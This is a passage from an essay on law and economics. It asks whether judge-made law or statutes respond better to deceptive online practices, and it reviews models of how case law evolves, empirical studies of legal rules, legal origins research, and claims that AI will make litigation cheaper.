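The article also weakens Dickinson's case for private law. In 2023 he argued that judges could respond quickly to new dark patterns. A year later he described how small losses, changing screens and arbitration clauses keep many of those patterns from coming before judges. If the FTC takes over these cases and settles most of them, as it has done with privacy complaints, the courts will still have few chances to develop the law.

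### Statutes go unenforced too

These obstacles do not prove that statutes work better, because statutes are also hard to enforce. Willis writes that agencies lack resources and impose penalties too small to deter deception, while competitors seldom have enough reason to sue. A private plaintiff suing under a consumer protection statute faces the same arbitration clauses, changing web pages and absent defendants as one alleging common-law fraud. Settlements end both kinds of private suit, as well as cases brought by agencies.

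Small losses are a greater obstacle to common-law claims than to statutory ones, because a legislature can write fixed damages or lawyers' fees into a statute. Standing is a greater obstacle to statutory claims, because a common-law claim usually involves a harm that courts already recognise. Public agencies avoid both the standing rule and the arbitration clauses, so for these two obstacles, who is suing matters more than whether judges or legislators made the law.

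A statute can also guide companies before anyone sues, whereas a precedent can guide them only after a court decides a case. ROSCA's disclosure rule, for example, guided companies long before the ruling against Amazon. The common law's general ban on fraud does, however, apply to a new trick from the start.

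## Economic models and measurements of how case law evolves

Because so many disputes end in arbitration or a settlement, litigants largely decide which rules judges review. Economists have asked whether case law can still improve under those conditions. Most judge a rule by its efficiency, and an efficient rule gives a duty to whoever can perform it at the lowest cost. Suppose a seller could prevent an unwanted renewal with a reminder that costs $1, while a customer would spend $5 worth of time keeping track of the date. An efficient rule would make the seller responsible, regardless of who is to blame.

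### Do bad rules lose in the end?

In 1977 Paul Rubin, an economist, and George Priest, a legal scholar, separately argued that the common law could become more efficient even if no judge tried to make it so. Richard Posner had argued four years earlier that appellate judges have career or personal reasons to favour efficient rules, but Rubin and Priest based their theory on the behaviour of litigants. Rubin (1982) later wrote in *Common Law and Statute Law* that people are more likely to challenge inefficient rules than efficient ones, so courts are more likely to overturn them. Priest wrote that this holds "whatever the method of judicial decision" (quoted in Thompson (2024), *AI and the law*).

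The standard model of settlement, which Thompson sets out, shows why bad rules might reach court more often. Suppose an injured customer claims $100,000. She puts her chance of winning at 60 per cent, the company at 40 per cent, and a trial would cost each side $15,000. She expects to gain $45,000 from a trial and the company expects to lose $55,000, so both would prefer a settlement between those figures. If the claim is instead for $200,000, she will want at least $105,000 and the company will pay no more than $95,000, so they go to trial. A bad rule imposes larger losses, so disputes over it involve larger sums and are more likely to go to trial.

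Suppose that courts decide a case on a bad rule in 30 per cent of years and on a good one in 10 per cent, and that the judge chooses between the two rules by tossing a coin. A bad rule then has a 15 per cent chance of being replaced each year, and a good one has a 5 per cent chance. In the long run, the good rule will be in force 75 per cent of the time, because at that share changes in each direction are equally frequent. Starting from a bad rule, the chance of having a good one after *n* years is 0.75 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ), or about 50 per cent after five years.

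Changing the assumptions shows what the result depends on:

| Assumption | Chance of a good rule after five years, starting from a bad one | Long-run share of good rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bad rule litigated in 30% of years, good rule in 10%, coin toss | 50% | 75% |
| Both litigation rates double | 69% | 75% |
| Settlements halve both rates | 31% | 75% |
| Arbitration removes two-thirds of the challenges to the bad rule and none of those to the good one | 20% | 50% |
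| Original rates, but judges choose the bad rule three times in four | 28% | 50% |

More litigation speeds up the process without changing where it ends, and settlements only slow it down if they remove challenges to good and bad rules equally. Arbitration clauses do lasting damage if they mainly keep challenges to bad rules out of court. Biased judges also do lasting damage, although more frequent challenges to bad rules partly offset it. If people challenged both rules equally often, the good rule would be in force only a quarter of the time under the judges in the last row.

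Rubin's version also requires both sides to expect similar disputes in future, because only parties that expect them have a reason to spend money on changing the rule. A subscription company may face the same rule thousands of times, while a customer who has lost $40 probably won't face it again. Litigation then favours the company's preferred rule, whether or not it is efficient. Class-action lawyers and public agencies can partly offset this because they bring similar cases repeatedly.

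Todd Zywicki, a law professor at George Mason University, objects that these models explain only the demand for legal rules. He points out that scholars have used litigants' behaviour to explain both why the common law once produced efficient rules and why it later moved away from them. He looks for the missing explanation in the supply of rules, meaning the conditions under which courts produce them.

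### How biased judges can improve a rule

Many judges have views about who should win. *The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007) models an appellate judge who can avoid following a disliked precedent by distinguishing it. Distinguishing takes effort, so the judge does it only if he or she dislikes the precedent enough. The judge must also identify a relevant fact that the earlier rule ignored, and that fact then becomes part of the law.

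For example, suppose half of all consent-screen notices are large and half small, half of each size are faint, and customers can read only the large, dark ones. One judge rules that large notices bind. That rule gives the wrong answer for the quarter of notices that are large but faint. A later judge who wants customers to win distinguishes the precedent in a case about a large, faint notice, and the rule becomes correct for every notice. But a later judge who favours companies might hold that dark notices also bind, whatever their size, which would double the number of wrong answers.

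Gennaioli and Shleifer conclude that biased judges distort the law, but that a range of biases also makes it develop. Judges who disagree with an earlier ruling have more reason to distinguish it, and so add more relevant facts to the law. Simply overruling it would discard the knowledge it contains. The law improves on average, but becomes fully efficient only under special conditions.

The Ninth Circuit's rulings on sign-in screens partly fit this account. Judges there have added position, colour and button labels to the facts they treat as relevant, but the results have not become easier to predict.

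### Precedent as an average of judges' views

In 2008, Giacomo Ponzetto and Patricio Fernandez compared case law with statutes in a model where judges have idiosyncratic preferences and departing from a precedent is costly. According to *Legal efficiency and consistency* (Anderlini, Felli and Riboni, 2020), Ponzetto and Fernandez concluded that precedents come to cluster around the efficient rule. As precedents become more consistent in their model, case law eventually does better than a statute and is easier to predict.

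As a simplified example, suppose the efficient amount of damages is $100, half the judges prefer $60 and half prefer $140, and each judge moves the precedent a quarter of the way towards the figure they prefer. Starting from $100, a generous judge raises it to $110 and a strict one then lowers it to $97.50. Over many cases, the precedent will typically be about $15 away from $100, although every judge prefers a figure $40 away.

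But Ponzetto and Fernandez assumed that the efficient rule stays the same. If a new technology raised the efficient amount from $100 to $200 and every judge's preferred amount rose by $100, the average precedent would be $125 after one case and about $176 after five. The caution that limits the influence of eccentric judges would also slow the law's response to the technology.

### When does precedent do better than a written code?

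Anderlini and colleagues compare common law with civil law in a model where the best rule can change. In civil law countries such as France, an enacted code is the main source of law and precedents do not formally bind judges. The model includes conservative judges, who mechanically follow the precedent or the code, and active judges, who try to do what is best for society.

Before an invention exists, the law should promise the inventor strong patent protection. Once it exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it. This tempts even active judges to weaken the patent, and a judge who thinks only about the present dispute will do so. Inventors who foresee this will invest less.

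Under civil law, the legislature limits how far judges can depart from the code. Since it expects active judges to be lenient, it writes a stricter rule than it wants. Conservative judges then apply the strict wording, while active judges are as lenient as the limits allow, so identical cases get different results.

Under common law, an active judge may choose any rule, but knows that conservative judges will follow it in later cases. A ruling that gives little protection would therefore discourage future inventors. In one version of the model, the ideal level of protection is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. If active judges care almost as much about the future as about the present, they choose zero when no judge follows precedent, about 0.43 when half do, and about 0.57 when nine in ten do.

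When conditions don't change, civil law does better if judges have little discretion or are nearly all of one type. Common law can do better if civil-law judges have wide discretion and the courts contain a suitable mix of types. Common-law decisions are also more consistent in the model, contrary to the usual belief that a code makes decisions more uniform. But judges in the model all want the same results and differ only in how closely they follow the rules. Judges who favoured one side would make common-law decisions vary too.

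In a further version of the model, conditions switch between two states, in which the ideal levels of protection are 0.92 and 0.6. The civil-law judges do not adapt at all. The common-law judges adapt, but less than they should, because they know that conservative successors may keep applying the new precedent after conditions change back. If conditions are as likely to switch as to stay the same, active judges choose roughly what is best on average. If there is a 95 per cent chance that conditions will stay the same, they respond much more to current conditions.

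In one model, common law does better than civil law, however little discretion civil-law judges have, if changes last long enough and most judges follow precedent and care enough about the future. Too much respect for precedent can still do harm. In one numerical example, society does best when 80 per cent of judges are conservative, because a higher share keeps outdated precedents in place for too long. In an earlier version of the work, Anderlini and colleagues concluded that case law works better where conditions vary enough or change often enough. In the later model, judges also respond cautiously to changes they expect to be brief.

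The comparison favours common law partly because the model's legislature writes its code once and cannot amend it. The paper justifies this assumption on the grounds that a legislature free to rewrite the code retroactively would give in to the same temptation as the judges, and nobody would invest. But real legislatures do amend their statutes, as New York did when it added "voice" to its privacy statute, and their changes usually apply only to future conduct.

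Everyone in the model also knows in advance what changes might occur and how likely they are, even though nobody can describe them precisely enough to write them into the law. The authors think common law would probably do better with changes that nobody had foreseen, but they don't model that case. New ways of deceiving people online are often closer to unforeseen changes than to the kind in the model.

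### One rule in 461 appeals

Most of these theories suggest that case law should improve or at least settle. Niblett, Posner and Shleifer tested this prediction on a single American doctrine in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (2010). Posner, the scholar who had defended the common law's efficiency in 1973, was by then a federal judge.

They chose the economic loss rule, which bars people from suing in tort for a purely financial loss. If a builder installs windows badly and the rain comes in, the owner has to rely on the contract to recover the cost of refitting them, but can sue in tort if the rain ruins the furniture. The three thought the rule was probably efficient in construction, where the people involved can usually allocate such risks by contract.

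They read every state appellate decision on the rule in construction disputes that they could find from 1970 to 2005, 461 in all, and recorded whether the court made an exception. Most states recognise some exceptions, such as fraud and damage to other property. An exception counted as idiosyncratic if courts elsewhere rejected it in similar cases. If the law was converging on an efficient rule, idiosyncratic exceptions should have become rarer.

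| Decision | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Applied the rule without an exception | 290 | 63% |
| Made a generally recognised exception | 114 | 25% |
| Made an idiosyncratic exception | 57 | 12% |

Idiosyncratic exceptions did become rarer for about twenty years, and by the mid-1990s courts were making them in only about a tenth of cases. The authors write that they would have reported convergence if they had done the study then. But over the next decade these exceptions became more common again, and the law did not settle on any rule. Part of the overall rise in exceptions occurred because plaintiffs changed their claims.

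Colorado's courts let property owners sue builders in tort for financial losses, but courts in neighbouring Utah did not. In 1999 Florida's Supreme Court let a home buyer sue an engineer who had missed structural defects, contrary to earlier decisions in the state.

The researchers accept that the judges may have been responding to differences between the cases that the study did not record. But the judges' own disagreements make this less plausible. At least one judge dissented in 19 per cent of the decisions that made an idiosyncratic exception, compared with 9 per cent of those that made a recognised one.

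The results do not refute every version of Rubin and Priest's argument. In the coin-toss example, a quarter of states would have the bad rule at any time, so some disagreement is normal. But the argument does not explain why courts moved towards one rule for two decades and then away from it. The researchers chose construction partly because its technology had barely changed. Construction cases are therefore a good place to look for convergence, but they cannot show how judges respond to an invention.

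### Comparing whole countries

Other economists have compared countries by the origin of their commercial law. In 1998 La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes, Shleifer and Vishny found that the British, French, German or Scandinavian origin of a country's law helped to explain how well it protected investors and how developed the country's banks and stock markets were. In *Law and Finance* (2002), Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine asked why legal origin helped to explain these differences.

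Researchers have tested two explanations for why financial markets differ between countries with different legal traditions. The political explanation is that English courts protected property owners against the Crown, whereas the French and German codes strengthened the state. It predicts weaker financial markets in both groups of civil-law countries. The other explanation is that some legal systems adapt better to new commercial needs. It predicts that countries with German law will do better than most with French law, because the German code's drafters accepted that judges would develop the law.

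French revolutionaries wanted a code so complete that judges would never have to interpret it. In practice, French judges interpreted the Napoleonic Code anyway, and built their law on compensation for injuries from one of its short articles. France's colonies received the code and its official theory, but they did not learn how French judges avoided its defects.

Beck and colleagues collected measures of the state's control over judges and of each legal system's ability to adapt. They used legal origin to predict both, then tested which prediction was related to financial development. The results supported adaptability over state control as the explanation. The researchers acknowledged that their measures were imperfect and that the two explanations are hard to separate, since state-controlled judges are also less likely to develop the law.

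This finding supports judge-made law less than it first appears to, because German commercial law is codified. In this account, it adapts well because judges have room to interpret it. Broad statutes such as the FTC Act work in a similar way.

A more basic difficulty is that many countries got their legal system from a colonial power, along with much else. René Stulz and Rohan Williamson point out that countries with British law are mostly Protestant and countries with French law mostly Catholic, so religion or culture might explain the differences in finance. Beck and colleagues reply that the link between legal origin and finance remains after controlling for religion, but nobody can control for everything a colonial power brought.

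Justice was more centralised in England than in France until the French Revolution. This contradicts an influential theory that traces the difference between the two countries' legal systems to medieval choices that supposedly left English justice more decentralised. The systems diverged because of political choices made between the mid-seventeenth and early nineteenth centuries, which may also have affected finance in ways other than through the law. Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales found that France's stock market was larger than America's in 1913, relative to the size of each economy. Legal origin has not changed since then, so it cannot by itself explain why America's market later became the larger one by that measure.

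Some of the original data were also unreliable. When Holger Spamann rechecked the laws behind a widely used index of shareholder protection, the advantage of common-law countries disappeared.

*State History, Legal Adaptability and Financial Development* (2018) gives the adaptability theory some support. German and Scandinavian civil-law countries begin with less developed finance than common-law countries, but their finance improves as their history of statehood lengthens. French civil-law countries do not show the same improvement. This adaptation takes place over a country's long history of statehood, so the result provides little evidence about how courts respond in the first few years of a new technology.

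### Will cheaper lawyers speed up the law?

Thompson applies Rubin and Priest's theory to generative AI, which he expects to make lawyers cheaper. In the example of the $100,000 claim, the two sides could settle for anything between $45,000 and $55,000. If AI halved each side's trial costs to $7,500, the customer would want at least $52,500 and the company would pay at most $47,500, so they would go to trial and the judge could reconsider the rule.

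The costs in this example would have to fall by more than a third to have that effect. Thompson cites a 2023 study in which AI made people 12 to 32 per cent faster at legal tasks, though AI models have improved greatly since.

He expects the biggest effect in tort law, because people injured by strangers have no contract with them. More trials would mean more challenges to inefficient rules and faster change. The prediction also holds in his model if the loser pays both sides' costs, as in England. An increase in baseless claims would not affect it, because in the model these are always settled or withdrawn before judgment.

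In contract and property law, AI lets lawyers write more thorough contracts for the same money, which prevents disputes. But it also makes lawsuits cheaper, so people have less reason to pay for a thorough contract. Thompson expects less litigation over commercial property and large infrastructure projects, where almost any gap in a contract is expensive, and more over mass consumer goods and commodities.

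Many deceptive practices fall between Thompson's categories, because fraud is a tort but the victim has often accepted the seller's terms. The buyer in his model decides how thorough the contract should be and hires a lawyer to write it, while a customer of a subscription website accepts whatever the company has drafted. Cheaper drafting could help the company write a better arbitration clause and keep the dispute away from judges. The prediction is more convincing for wrongs between strangers, which arbitration clauses do not cover.

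AI could also make settlements more common because, as Thompson notes, it may help people predict the outcome of a trial. If the customer and the company in the example both put her chance of winning at 50 per cent, they could always save money by settling, however little the trial cost. More suits could also lengthen waits for judgment if the number of judges did not rise. In the coin-toss model, if AI doubled the litigation rates, the law would improve sooner, but the long-run share of good rules would still be 75 per cent.

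If his theory is right, tort cases that reach judgment should increase faster than contract cases as lawyers adopt AI, and courts should overturn tort precedents more often. A rise in lawsuits alone would be weak evidence for it, because most of them might still settle.

### The missing measure of speed

In the coin-toss example, a court takes an average of six years and eight months to replace a bad rule, or three years and four months if the litigation rates double. Those times follow entirely from the invented rates. None of the studies described here measures how quickly courts or legislatures respond to a new technology.

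Thompson cites historical research that links the spread of railways and heavy machinery to the shift from strict liability to negligence, and links more complex manufacturing to the later rise of strict liability for products. This suggests that technology influences which rules courts adopt, but it does not show whether legislatures would have adopted them sooner.

To compare the speed of case law and statutes, researchers would need to know how long courts took to first rule on each of many practices and how long they took to settle the rule. They would need similar figures for statutes, including how long each took to come into force and how long its meaning stayed unclear. They would also have to find the practices outside the law reports, perhaps in consumer complaints, because a sample of decided cases would leave out every practice no court had ruled on and so make courts look faster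 than they are.
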